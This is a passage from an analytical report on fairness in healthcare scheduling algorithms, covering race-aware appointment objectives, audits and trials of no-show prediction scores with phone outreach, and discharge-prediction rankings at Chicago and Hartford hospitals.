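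The race-aware objective minimises the wait of whichever group waits longer. Here it gives the order A, D+E, B, C, which only swaps B and C in the last two slots. A gap of 71% remains in the original direction, because five patients allow few orders and the two groups' scores do not overlap. Double-booking A and B gives the smallest percentage gap, but it raises both groups' average waits to about 13 minutes. A clinic that tracked only the gap could mistake this for the best schedule, because a percentage gap does not show how long people wait.

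Minimizing the longest individual wait does not help choose among the first three orders, because in each of them the longest expected wait is 10.8 minutes, for whoever has the appointment after D and E. *Mitigating Delays and Unfairness in Appointment Systems* offers a way to break such ties, called lexicographic min-max fairness, in which the planner makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Applied to these waits, the rule selects the lowest-cost schedule, in which C, D and E wait three times as long as A and B. A rule that is impartial between individuals can therefore leave a large gap between groups, which may partly explain why the race-unaware objective left an 8% gap at the clinic.

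A quota does little better. The good slots are at 9:00 and 10:30, since the others are either double-booked or come straight after the double booking. If the clinic reserves one of them for C, D or E, the optimizer's best schedule gives C the 10:30 slot. Her expected wait falls only from 10.8 to 9.7 minutes, and she still waits longer than D and E, who share a slot and wait 9 minutes. The optimizer will usually give them the good slot that is worth least, so a clinic that uses quotas should check patients' waits as well as their slots.

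### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the efficiency lost, in percent, when a planner adds a fairness requirement. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), introduced the measure and worked out how high it can go. They consider n parties who each receive some benefit from a shared resource, and they define the efficient allocation as the one with the largest total benefit. Max-min fairness instead raises the smallest benefit as far as possible. If every party could reach the same maximum benefit, the price of max-min fairness is at most

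1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

Max-min fairness reduces the total benefit by at most 11% with two parties and 64% with nine. For proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, the limit with n parties is 1 − (2√n − 1) / n, or 44% for nine. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness (2025)* reviews when these limits are exact. The max-min limit is exact for any number of parties.

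A small example reaches the 11% limit. Suppose the efficient plan gives one party a benefit of 1 and the other 0.5, and each unit taken from the first gives the second half a unit. Taking a third of a unit from the first adds a sixth to the second, which leaves both with two-thirds. The total falls from 1.5 to 1.33, a loss of 11%.

The limit rises with the number of parties, so protecting one of two groups may cause a smaller loss than protecting the worst-off of many individuals. The clinic's losses of 1% and 4% fit this pattern. The theorem does not guarantee the pattern, because it applies to benefits, whereas a scheduler minimises something such as waiting time, and a small amount of waiting can easily rise by a large percentage. In the five-patient example, total waiting rises by 14% or 27%, well above the two-party limit.

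The percentage also depends on how much idle time and overtime add to the schedule's weighted total. Exchanging B and C in the schedule with the lowest total raises patients' combined waiting time by 14% and leaves idle time and overtime unchanged. If every minute has the same weight, the total rises by 7%. If a minute of idle time or overtime counts as ten minutes of waiting, the total rises by only 1.2%. A 1% loss of schedule quality could therefore come with a much larger increase in waiting, but Shanklin and colleagues report the figure without the weights.

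### Does everyone win?

Public accounts of the race-aware objective are enthusiastic. Samorani said in a statement quoted by Jercich that clinics could nearly eradicate the disparity "without negatively affecting the clinic efficiency", and the INFORMS press release refers to parity among all patients. The Black Women's Health Imperative, whose president co-authored the study, presented the findings as a possible gain for both health systems and patients in its announcement (BWHI, 2019).

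But other patients will probably wait longer. Suppose other patients now wait 20 minutes on average and Black patients, who make up 30% of those attending, wait 26. The overall average is 21.8 minutes. If the clinic closes the gap without changing that average, Black patients will wait 4.2 minutes less and everyone else 1.8 minutes longer. Many people would accept this transfer, especially as other patients' shorter waits came partly from giving Black patients the worse slots. To close the gap without making anyone wait longer, the clinic would have to shorten the average wait, which would normally mean more idle time or overtime.

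The claim that everyone benefits is stronger if the clinic is switching from overbooking without individual predictions. The losses of 14% and 1% imply that the race-aware schedule costs about 11% less than that method, and neither produces a significant gap between the two groups. Both groups could wait less than before, depending on how much of the saving is in the doctor's time rather than in patients' waiting time.

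The 1% should be higher where the groups' scores overlap less. In the five-patient example, an extreme case with no overlap, even the best mixture of orders closes the gap only by adding 16% to total waiting. The effect on each group also depends on the make-up of the clinic. If 90% of patients were Black and the waits were again 26 and 20 minutes, closing the gap at the same average would shorten each Black patient's wait by 0.6 minutes and lengthen each other patient's by 5.4.

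The weights can change such percentages a great deal. *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, 2026) minimises the usual weighted sum of waiting, idle time and overtime. In its simulated sessions with ten patients and 150 minutes of clinic time, a schedule based on coarser no-show estimates had a weighted total 12% higher than one that used each patient's own probabilities when idle time and waiting had equal weight. When idle time weighed ten times as much as waiting, the total was 55% higher. The paper did not test a fairness requirement, but there is no reason to expect the increase from one to be less sensitive to the weights. A clinic would have to repeat the four-way comparison with its own patients and weights.

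Poor patients outside the protected group are the most likely to end up worse off. If the optimizer moves Black patients out of bad slots, other patients have to take those slots, and the replacements that worsen the schedule least are those with high no-show scores. Many of them will be poor, like the families who missed more appointments at the children's hospital in Toronto.

In the five-patient example, suppose C and D are Black, and E is a poor white patient who is just as likely to attend. Under the plain sum, the three are interchangeable, so each has an equal chance of getting the 10:00 slot, where the wait is 10.8 minutes, and each waits 9.6 minutes on average. The race-aware objective puts C and D together at 9:30, where they wait 9 minutes each. Two orders then tie, and the one with less total waiting always puts E at 10:00. The average wait of Black patients falls and the schedule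 cost does not change, so no measure based only on race and cost would show that E now waits longer on average.

A clinic could define its groups by income or language as well as race, and protect whichever group waits longest. This would require data that many clinics do not collect, and averages for small groups are unreliable. The Toronto researchers leave open how to design an equitable schedule, but they recommend monitoring equity continuously, with separate checks for different seasons and years. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* covers this point among its limitations.

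A fairer schedule might eventually make up for a loss of schedule quality if shorter waits made patients more likely to return. In the simulations of Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, a 10% fall in every patient's no-show probability reduced the average cost by about 6%. On that basis, a fall of around 2% would offset a 1% loss of schedule quality. However, there is little direct evidence that shorter waits bring patients back.

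### Scheduling research in 2025 and 2026

Recent scheduling models include fairness among their objectives, but often this is fairness to staff. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling (2025)* compares an optimizer's rosters with six months of a health provider's past schedules. In the worst months, the past schedules left up to 23% of clinic shifts and 32% of procedure shifts uncovered, while the optimizer covered all of them. The optimizer also divided types of shift more evenly relative to clinicians' contracts, but matched their predicted preferences less closely.

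*A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling (2026)* assigns outpatients to days, scanners and radiologists over a week. Its models predict how long each radiologist will need for each patient, and the optimizer balances the radiologists' workloads while keeping the penalty for unsuitable appointments low. That penalty can reflect patients' preferences, so the method could accommodate someone who cannot come during working hours, but its fairness term covers only the radiologists.

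Other new work keeps the traditional goals. *Deep Learning–Assisted Appointment Scheduling Under Uncertainty* optimizes provider utilisation and patient waiting, and Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi's objective has no term for differences between groups.

The closest recent counterpart to the clinic study is *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to decide whether to single-book or double-book each patient who asks for an appointment. The researchers built a simulator from about 100,000 appointments at a large Middle Eastern health provider and trained ten versions of the software, each prioritizing a different combination of three aims: exactly one patient attending each slot, few double-booked slots where both patients come, and an expected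 attendance close to one per slot. The third aim is called "attendance balance", but it concerns attendance per slot, not balance between groups of patients.

Nine of the ten versions achieved exactly one attendance in 76% to 79% of slots, compared with 64% for single-booking and 68% to 71% for simple rules that double-booked patients above a fixed no-show risk. The tenth version, which was designed only to avoid double attendance, achieved 63.5%. Both patients came to between 6% and 9% of double-booked slots, far below the roughly 36% expected if patients had been paired at random, given that about 60% of all patients attended. But the simulator drew attendance from the same no-show scores that the software used, so real results would depend on how well calibrated those scores are.

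The study does not model waiting times or report any effects by group, including how often each group was double-booked. A high no-show score was the strongest influence on the decision to double-book, and the inputs to that score include the patient's preferred language and share of past no-shows. The software could therefore concentrate double bookings on speakers of particular languages without affecting any of the reported results. The records also contain patients' sex and age, and the code is public, so the researchers could count double bookings by language, sex and age with little extra work.

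## No-show scores in use in San Francisco, Texas and Cleveland

A clinic can offer help to patients with high no-show scores, as Sheffield Children's did with transport, instead of double-booking their slots. Health systems in San Francisco, Fort Worth and Cleveland have each published an account of the no-show model that came with their electronic record software. The San Francisco system had to decide what staff should do with the scores, the Fort Worth system tested their accuracy, and the Cleveland system ran a randomized trial of acting on them.

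### San Francisco: a hospital that declined to overbook

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) uses Epic's record software, which includes a no-show score. Murray, Wachter and Cucina examined the model before the hospital used it and published their findings in *Health Affairs Forefront* in January 2020. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, they were concerned about inputs including ethnicity, body mass index and financial class, a billing category that reflects how a patient pays. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, also lists religion and past no-shows as inputs.

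Murray and her colleagues feared that overbooking based on these scores would mean care being "systematically diverted from individuals who are already marginalized". Their concern went beyond waiting times. If both patients come to a shared slot, the doctor has to see two people in the time meant for one. The usual scheduling objective is calculated as if each visit takes as long as it needs and delays carry over to later patients, but a doctor who is running behind may hurry instead. Patients in shared slots could then get shorter visits as well as longer waits, and the objective has no term for the lost visit time.

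The UCSF team first rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics. They concluded that this would not be enough, because patients may have missed past appointments when they could not leave work. They also gave the example of a patient with obesity who has trouble getting around, manages to arrive on time and finds the slot overbooked. Samorani and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted socio-economic inputs and still found a 10% waiting gap, so they changed the objective. UCSF instead limited staff to "patient-positive" uses of the score, such as extra outreach to people at high risk of missing an appointment.

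Twelve clinics adopted the system, and their no-show rates fell by an average of 9% from the year before. This is a relative fall, so a clinic with a rate of 15% would have dropped to about 13.7%. There were no comparison clinics, so something else that changed that year may have caused the fall. UCSF also did not measure how long patients would have waited under overbooking. It based its decision on an argument about who would be harmed if the predictions were wrong, and the calculations on the specialty clinic's records seem to support that argument.

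Other developers still design for double-booking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, published five years after the UCSF article, proposes it for children's clinics in West Virginia, using a model whose most influential inputs include employment status and type of insurance. As safeguards, clinics would double-book only towards the middle of a session, and at most twice in four hours. The paper also cites the 30% waiting gap and responds by checking that the model predicts well for each racial group. That check cannot settle UCSF's objection, because children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, missed more appointments in the West Virginia data. A score that was equally accurate for every group would still put them in shared slots more often.

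### Texas: one error with opposite effects

JPS Health Network is a safety-net system in Fort Worth that treats many people who cannot pay. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested Epic's score on 92,457 adults at twelve JPS community clinics. They used the first appointment each patient had booked between May 2022 and April 2023. Patients missed 23.0% of these appointments. About 43% of the patients paid for themselves or relied on charity care.

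The score barely separated people who came from those who did not, with an AUC of 0.58. Studies that develop new models typically report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.95, according to a 2025 review that Flagel cites.

Across all patients, the model predicted 99 no-shows for every 100 that occurred. But it overestimated the risk for patients with high scores and underestimated it for those with low scores. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.41. By a rough calculation from these figures, patients with a score of 50% missed about a third of their appointments, and those with a score of 10% missed about 17%.

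Errors also differed between groups. The last column of the table gives predicted no-shows as a percentage of actual no-shows, so a figure below 100 means the model predicted too few.

| Group | Share of patients | AUC | Predicted no-shows per 100 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 33.7% | 0.58 | 101 |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 30.5% | 0.58 | 86 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 23.2% | 0.60 | 105 |
| All other patients | 12.6% | 0.53 | 127 |

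The last group combines Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and mixed-race patients with people who gave no race or ethnicity, so the figures cannot show whose risk the model overestimated most.

Suppose a Black woman and a man from the last group each have a real no-show risk of 25%. If the average errors apply to them, her score will be about 21% and his about 32%. A clinic that double-books the patients with the highest scores will put him in a shared slot and give her one of her own, although they are equally likely to come. It will also misjudge how crowded the shared slots will be. For two patients like him, the scores imply a 47% chance that both come, but the true chance is 56%.

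If the clinic uses the scores to decide whom to phone, he benefits from the same errors. With a threshold of 25%, the clinic calls him but not her. An unnecessary call takes a minute or two of his time, while she may miss an appointment she would have kept if called. Agovi and colleagues warn of such missed opportunities for some racial and ethnic groups, depending on the threshold.

At a clinic that double-books, underestimating Black patients' risk gives them better slots than an accurate score would. Correcting the calibration there would make the predictions fairer by the usual statistical test, but would probably lengthen Black patients' waits. At a clinic that uses the score to decide whom to phone, the same correction would mean more Black patients get a call. An audit of a no-show score therefore needs to start with how staff use it. The underestimate is also an average, and because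 the scores are too spread out, the model may well overestimate the risk of the Black patients with the highest scores.

Agovi and colleagues found a modest use for the model. At some risk thresholds between 20% and 30%, phoning only the patients above the threshold was better than phoning everyone or no one. A 25% threshold suits a clinic willing to make three unnecessary calls to reach one patient who was going to miss the appointment.

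They tested the first version of Epic's model, but not the second. When they applied the second version's definition of a no-show to the first version's scores, the scores ranked patients better but were less well calibrated, and the benefit disappeared. This does not show how the second version itself performs. The main analysis counted patients who left without being seen as not having missed their appointment, even if they gave up after a long wait.

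### Cleveland: live calls to patients at risk

MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland, tested phone outreach in a randomized project that Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2023. The project covered adult internal-medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. All of them received the usual automatic reminders, and schedulers also tried to phone a randomly chosen half. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), the project ran from January to September 2022, and schedulers offered transport or a telehealth visit to patients who mentioned difficulty attending.

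Flagel describes the model as Epic's random forest, trained on local data. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The university's account is less precise, saying that the researchers "built an AI model in Epic", which suggests a new model. The model's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.58 at JPS. Local training may explain much of the difference, though the two health systems also had different patients and may have counted no-shows differently. Race was not an input, but the team checked the model's calibration separately for Black and white patients before using it.

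The no-show rate was 33% among the 2,858 patients in the group that received calls and 36% among the 2,982 who had only the usual reminders. For Black patients, the rates were 36% and 42%. The gap between Black patients' rate and the overall rate was therefore three percentage points with calls and six without. The calls must have reduced the rate among other patients by less than three points, and by close to zero if about half the patients were Black.

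Case Western Reserve University announced a 36% reduction in no-shows among Black patients. The trial's rates show a relative reduction of about 14%, from 42% to 36%, so the university probably mistook the final rate for the reduction.

Tarabichi's explanation is that automatic reminders do not reach everyone in a city where many people lack reliable internet access, and that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. This fits the results, but the trial did not compare patients with and without internet access. It also tested the call and the offers of help together, so it is unclear how much the transport contributed.

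### Other trials of reminders

Studies beyond Cleveland also support outreach. Oikonomidi and colleagues (2023) reviewed seven randomized trials and one non-randomized study in which a model selected patients for an intervention. According to Flagel's summary, three trials of phone calls had a median relative risk of 0.61, meaning patients in the call group missed about 61 appointments for every 100 missed in the comparison group. In one trial of patient navigators, staff who help people get care, the relative risk was 0.55. Text messages had a smaller effect, with a relative risk of 0.91 in a single trial of 158,669 appointments. Three studies of overbooking gave only very uncertain evidence of any effect.

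Two newer trials had different results. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. The researchers first surveyed 186 people who had missed appointments. The most common reason, given by 22%, was that they had not known about the appointment. The researchers then randomized 59,994 high-risk patients to text reminders alone or to texts plus an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The call reduced no-shows and raised the share of completed appointments from 75.9% to 77.8%, with the largest rise among Black patients. Completed appointments are the better measure here because a call can also lower the no-show rate by prompting people to cancel.

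*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at University Hospital Zurich that randomly assigned patients with a high predicted risk of missing an MRI scan to a phone call group or a control group. One member of staff phoned 274 patients and reached 158. The two groups missed almost exactly the same share of appointments. Patients who answered the call missed 18.4% and those who did not missed 26.7%, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway. The trial was too small to rule out a fall or a rise of about six percentage points in missed appointments, so it does not contradict the Cleveland result.

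The table compares these two trials with MetroHealth's and with an earlier trial of calls in American primary care by Shah and colleagues (2016).

| Trial | Type of call | No-shows without call | No-shows with call | Patients assigned a call per no-show prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care, 2016 | live | 29.2% | 22.8% | 16 |
| MetroHealth, all patients | live | 36% | 33% | 33 |
| MetroHealth, Black patients | live | 42% | 36% | 17 |
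| Penn Medicine | automated | 11.3% | 9.6% | 59 |
| Zurich | live | 22.0% | 21.9% | no measurable effect |

None of these trials shows that a clinic needs the score. According to Flagel, no study has directly compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone. Better reminders can reduce no-shows without any prediction. In a trial at 14 Israeli hospitals, the most effective wording of a text message reduced no-shows from 21.1% to 14.2%. In *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders*, a trial with 54,066 patients, those reminded both three days and one day ahead missed 4.4% of visits, compared with 5.8% for those reminded only three days ahead and 5.3% for those reminded only one day ahead. A score is most useful when the help, such as a long conversation or a taxi, takes too much staff time or money to offer to everyone.

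### Transport and other practical help

Even then, a simple count may be enough to find the people who need help. At the Cone Health Cancer Center in Greensboro, North Carolina, patients missed about 3% of radiation appointments on average, but 12% to 15% in two postcodes that cover a poor, mostly Black part of the city. Donnelly-DeRoven (2022) reports that the pattern shocked the centre's staff. Missed visits are often accepted as normal, but the staff responded with a transport programme.

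When a clinic uses no-show scores to overbook, a postcode can act as a proxy for race, which could put Black patients in shared slots. Staff in Greensboro used postcodes to decide where to send cars. Several developers now leave such information out of their scores. This makes sense if a clinic might use the scores to overbook, but if it only uses them to offer help, some people who need a ride might never be offered one.

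Seattle Children's kept race out of its model and looked at the results by race afterwards. It set out to reduce its 8.8% rate of missed outpatient appointments, then shifted its focus to barriers to care when the data showed higher rates among underrepresented groups. Children's Hospital Association's *Reducing Missed Appointments by Addressing Social Needs* (2024) reports a 4% reduction in missed appointments. Seattle Children's itself reports a 36% reduction among Black patients at one clinic, where staff worked with the hospital's centre for health equity to help families overcome barriers to attending. Neither figure is based on a comparison with a control group. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments*, a before-and-after comparison at a practice for teenagers and young adults, also found a reduction among Black patients, whose rate fell from 31.4% to 27.8%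 in the year after personal calls began, while white patients' rate did not change significantly.

I.M. Matters' *Transportation doesn't fix all no-show woes* (2018) reports that some American health systems found free rides less effective than they had hoped. A free ride does not help a patient who cannot leave work.

### How far the scores have spread

According to Agovi and colleagues, more than 142 organisations were using Epic's no-show model in 2025. Kaiser Permanente Washington (2022) has extended its own risk-prediction work to more than a dozen services, including cardiology and oncology. Smaller clinics can buy scores from other vendors. Fox, in *This FQHC slashed its patient no-show rate with AI in 3 months*, describes a New York community health centre that used eClinicalWorks' model and reported a 154% increase in attendance among the patients most likely to miss appointments.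 That could mean a rise from 10% to about 25%, for example. Azara Healthcare excludes race, ethnicity and postcode from its score, and tells clinics that the aim is to direct outreach and not to "overbook blindly".

These numbers count the clinics that have a score but show little about how schedulers use it. One large American health system scores every appointment and updates the score nightly in the week before, but lets each department decide how to respond. Flagel calls overbooking a common use. Without a central rule, one department in a hospital could phone patients with high scores while another double-books them.

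Several NHS hospital trusts in England have tried no-show models, but most have not published the results in journals. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. A trust with ten hospitals bought a model from an American supplier and adjusted it with about 18 months of local data. In 2024, clerks in nine outpatient services phoned patients to ask whether they were coming and, according to the script, whether they needed transport or an interpreter.

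In the first phase, services phoned between 3% and 39% of their patients, and no-show rates fell significantly in three of the nine. All three were also trying other ways to reduce missed appointments. In one, the rate fell by 0.4 percentage points although clerks had phoned only 3% of patients. The calls could explain this only if they lowered the rate among those patients by about 13 points, twice the effect among Black patients in Cleveland. Another service's rate rose from 20.4% to 22.2%, but Laverty and colleagues tested only for reductions. Four services took part in a second phase, and the rate fell significantly in one of them, from 20.4% to 19.1%.

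The researchers also watched the clerks at work, and their observations matter more for cost shifting than the rates do. Most clerks did not use the script. Some calls lasted 20 seconds and offered no help, and when a patient asked for transport, staff often did not know how to arrange it. Some clerks openly avoided patients who did not speak English as a first language. All three observers noted that other clerks seemed to skip names that were "not obviously British".

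The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model after concerns about bias in the United States. This could not prevent bias in whom the clerks called, because they could see patients' names. Laverty and colleagues report no results by ethnic group, although comparing the patients on each list with those staff phoned would show any such bias. The results NHS England has publicised from Mid and South Essex and Sheffield Children's, described earlier, are also totals. England therefore has some evidence that these tools can bring more patients in, but very little evidence about which patients they bring in.

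### What outreach costs

Overbooking costs a clinic almost nothing because the burden falls on patients, who wait longer. Outreach takes staff time that the clinic has to pay for, so a manager with a tight budget has a reason to prefer overbooking even where outreach works better.

Yet calls can save more money than they cost. MetroHealth's overall result implies that it takes about 33 calls to prevent one no-show. Assuming five minutes a call, a scheduler would spend two and three-quarter hours on them. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* puts a doctor's average loss from an unused slot at about $200, so the calls would be worth making if a scheduler's time cost less than about $72 an hour. Automated calls take up a scheduler's time only if the patient asks for something.

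A clinic might still not make the calls if it lacks staff, as happened at the English trust. In its business case, the trust assumed that clerks could fit the calls into their normal work, so it provided no extra staff. Two services stopped within weeks because of sickness and lack of cover, and managers described the calls as "nice to have". The trust kept the model and has since given services a tool for estimating the staff time they need.

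Calls also free up appointments, a benefit that counts of prevented no-shows leave out. Many of the English patients used the call to cancel or rebook, and some said they had already tried to cancel without success. If a patient cancels three days ahead, the clinic can give the slot to someone else. This fills a slot that would have been empty, which is the purpose of double-booking, without making two patients share it.

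Phoning double-booked patients can leave more of them waiting, because more of them come. If two patients who each have a 40% chance of missing the appointment share a slot, both will come 36% of the time. If calls work as well as the median in Oikonomidi and colleagues' review, each patient's risk falls to about 24%, and both will come 57% of the time. Software may not allow for this, since Azara says its score cannot yet account for reminders or staff outreach. Calls can also cause crowding without double-booking. *Reducing non-attendance in outpatient appointments* reports that calls to likely no-shows worked so well that they overloaded the hospital's schedule. A clinic that relies on some patients not coming has to book fewer people when attendance rises.

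### What a call cannot fix

Many high-risk patients miss appointments even when reminded. In the trial of two automated reminders, 20.5% of high-risk patients who received both still did not come, compared with about 25% of those who received only one. At MetroHealth, a third of patients in the group that received calls missed their visits. Reminders tell people when an appointment is, but they do not address distrust of the clinic or feeling unsafe there, which kept many of Lindsay and colleagues' interviewees away.

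A no-show score does not distinguish these patients from those who forget. It estimates who will miss an appointment, which, as Flagel points out, is different from estimating whose attendance a given kind of help would change. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk because she loses track of dates, and another has a 60% risk because her employer will not release her. A clerk who works down the list calls the 60% patient first, although a call is more likely to help the patient who loses track of dates. Trial results differ on how much this matters in practice. At Penn Medicine, automated calls reduced no-shows most among the quarter of patients with the highest risk. In the one English service with results by level of risk, clerks phoned the high-risk patients most, but the no-show rate fell significantly only in the medium-risk group.

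Telehealth spares patients the journey and some of the time off work. In *Closing the gap*, the odds of missing a telehealth visit were 63% lower than for an in-person visit, after adjustment for differences between patients. Black and Hispanic patients still missed more telehealth visits than white patients.

Some no-shows stem from how clinics organise appointments. *Nudging New York* analysed 53,149 visits to eleven clinics for disadvantaged patients, where a reminder had very little effect on no-shows. The strongest predictor was whether the appointment was with a regular, assigned provider, followed by how far ahead it was. Patients with a regular doctor may differ from others in ways the records do not capture, so assigning doctors to everyone might achieve less than the association suggests, but a clinic could test this. It could also offer its earliest dates to patients with high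 scores, an option that Medical Economics mentions alongside reminders and transport.

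## Ranking hospital patients by how soon they can leave

Clinics that use no-show scores for outreach call the patients least likely to come. Hospitals that predict discharge often work in the opposite order and first help the patients closest to leaving. They do this because beds are scarce, and a bed freed by a discharge can go to someone waiting in the emergency department. An hour spent on a patient who could leave tomorrow is likely to free a bed sooner than an hour spent on one who will stay another two weeks.

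Earlier discharge is usually good for the patient too. In Siwicki (2026), *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics*, Daniel Kombert, a physician and manager at the Connecticut hospital network Hartford HealthCare, points out that unnecessary days in hospital expose patients to infections, falls and loss of strength. Most patients well enough to leave would therefore benefit from help leaving, but hospitals have too few staff to help them all at once.

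### How help goes to the patients who need it least

In American hospitals, case managers do much of the work of arranging discharges. They get approval from insurers, find places in nursing homes and order equipment for patients' homes. A hospital that wants to shorten its average length of stay might train a model on past admissions to predict who will leave within two days. Some of those past patients were well enough to go but stayed because they lived alone, could not climb their stairs or were waiting for a nursing-home place. The model learns from the date patients left, not the date they were well enough to leave, so it treats a social delay like a medical one.

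Each morning the software ranks patients by how soon they are expected to leave, and the case managers start at the top. A man with a home, good insurance and a daughter who can collect him ranks high, and a case manager finishes his paperwork that day. A woman with the same illness and none of these advantages ranks low, partly because patients like her have had to wait in the past. She needs a nursing-home application that takes a week, but nobody starts it because of her low rank. Her long stay then becomes part of the data for the next version of the model.

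The predictions for both patients can be accurate. A team in Chicago found that a more accurate model can lead to even less help for people like her.

### The University of Chicago model

The case first appeared in print as a thought experiment. In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) ask readers to imagine a hospital that predicts which patients will leave earliest and directs its case managers to them. They say only in their conclusion that the example comes from University of Chicago Medicine. Marshall Chin, a co-author and a professor of healthcare ethics there, gave a fuller account in a December 2018 interview with UChicago Medicine, *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*.

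According to Chin, the hospital's data analytics group first built the model from clinical data, then found that adding patients' postcodes made it better at identifying who would have short stays. Patients from poor or predominantly Black neighbourhoods were more likely to stay longer, so the model with postcodes would have directed extra case managers to patients who were mostly white, better educated and richer.

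Chin says that the analysts saw this themselves and were "horrified". They then worked with James Williams, the hospital's director of diversity, and its Diversity and Equity Committee. Rajkomar and colleagues, however, say that the analysts and the committee's experts identified the problem together. The two groups also designed a checklist for building and deploying models at the hospital.

The hospital probably never used the postcode version to assign case managers, since Chin describes only what it "would have" done, but neither account states this. Nor does either explain whether the hospital returned to the clinical model, built a new one or dropped the project, and the only replacement they mention is the checklist. They give no figures for the model's accuracy, the improvement from postcodes or the number of patients who would have lost help, and the hospital does not appear to have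 published any elsewhere. The case shows that a capable, well-meaning team can build such a model, but it provides no evidence that the model harmed anyone.

If the hospital had deleted the postcodes, it would still have been ranking patients by how soon they could leave. Rajkomar and colleagues instead suggest equal allocation, which means giving each group a proportionate share of the help, adjusted if necessary for differences in illness. A hospital can do this by lowering the score that patients from poorer areas need to qualify for help.

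Equal allocation changes how much help each group gets, but patients within each group are still ranked by how soon they can leave. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 40 of them from poorer areas, and its case managers can take on 20. The ranking might select 16 patients from richer areas and 4 from poorer ones, whereas equal allocation would select 12 and 8. But those 8 would be the ones who could leave soonest, and most of them would have a home and someone to look after them, while a homeless patient would still be near the bottom of the list.

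To avoid this, a hospital has to reconsider what the model is for. In *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues report the advice of an expert panel convened by two US health agencies. The panel wants developers to make equity a goal when they first define the problem, and to monitor how the finished system allocates resources. In Chicago, making equity a goal would have meant asking which patients most needed a case manager before asking which would leave first.

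### Who stays longer

This kind of ranking can disadvantage a racial group if its members stay longer than other patients, and differences in length of stay vary between hospitals. Among about 1.5 million adult admissions in New York State in 2017, Black patients stayed 0.68 days longer than white patients on average at the least racially diverse hospitals. At the most diverse hospitals, they stayed 0.07 days less, but 0.16 days (about four hours) longer after adjustment for age, diagnosis, insurance, neighbourhood income and other factors. Before adjustment, Hispanic patients had shorter stays than white patients, by 0.17 days at the least diverse hospitals and 0.92 days at the most diverse.

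A ranking by predicted discharge could therefore favour Hispanic patients at some hospitals while disadvantaging Black patients. The adjusted gap of four hours is small, but it excludes any difference that comes from insurance or neighbourhood income, and a model can use both to rank patients. Small differences can also matter when many patients have similar scores and case managers can help only those above a cut-off.

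The New York data do not include individual income, marital status or whether patients had relatives who could help, so they cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from these circumstances. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a 1988 study for the link between poverty and long stays. It compared patients of different social and economic backgrounds within the same diagnosis groups, but hospital care has changed a great deal since then. The Chicago team reported its more recent finding without numbers.

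### Hartford HealthCare: seven hospitals and shorter stays

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used at seven Hartford HealthCare hospitals with more than 2,400 beds. Every morning it estimates each inpatient's chance of leaving within 24 and 48 hours. It also predicts deaths, moves into and out of intensive care, and whether the patient will go home alone, go home with services or move to a care facility.

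A patient gets a green alert if the predicted chance of leaving exceeds 25% within 24 hours or 40% within 48 hours. Both thresholds were originally 50%, but after three months staff wanted to identify more potential discharges. At the main hospital, the lower thresholds caught 75% of the patients who left within 48 hours, up from 60%, while the share of alerts that proved correct fell from 70% to 62%. The model also ranked patients there better than the discharge dates doctors entered, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.64 for discharge within 48 hours.

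Na and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on length of stay by comparing 15 groups of wards, or units, that had fully adopted it by 2023 with 12 that had not. The table gives the average stay in days for patients who left between mid-January and mid-April.

| Units | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 that fully used the tool in 2023 | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| 12 that did not yet fully use it | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

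The reported reduction of 0.67 days compares actual stays in the units with the tool to a projection based on the comparison units. Stays in the comparison units rose by 0.89 days over the two years. The same increase would have brought stays in the units with the tool to 5.65 days in 2023, which is 0.67 more than the actual figure. Compared with 2022, stays in the units with the tool fell by only 0.12 days.

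The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Hartford did not choose the units at random, and it picked three of the hospitals partly for their willingness to experiment. But some doctors in the comparison units already used the predictions, which would make the estimate too low. The averages also count patients only when they leave. Someone still waiting for a nursing-home place in mid-April does not appear in that year's figure, so the averages can leave out the patients a discharge ranking is most likely to neglect.

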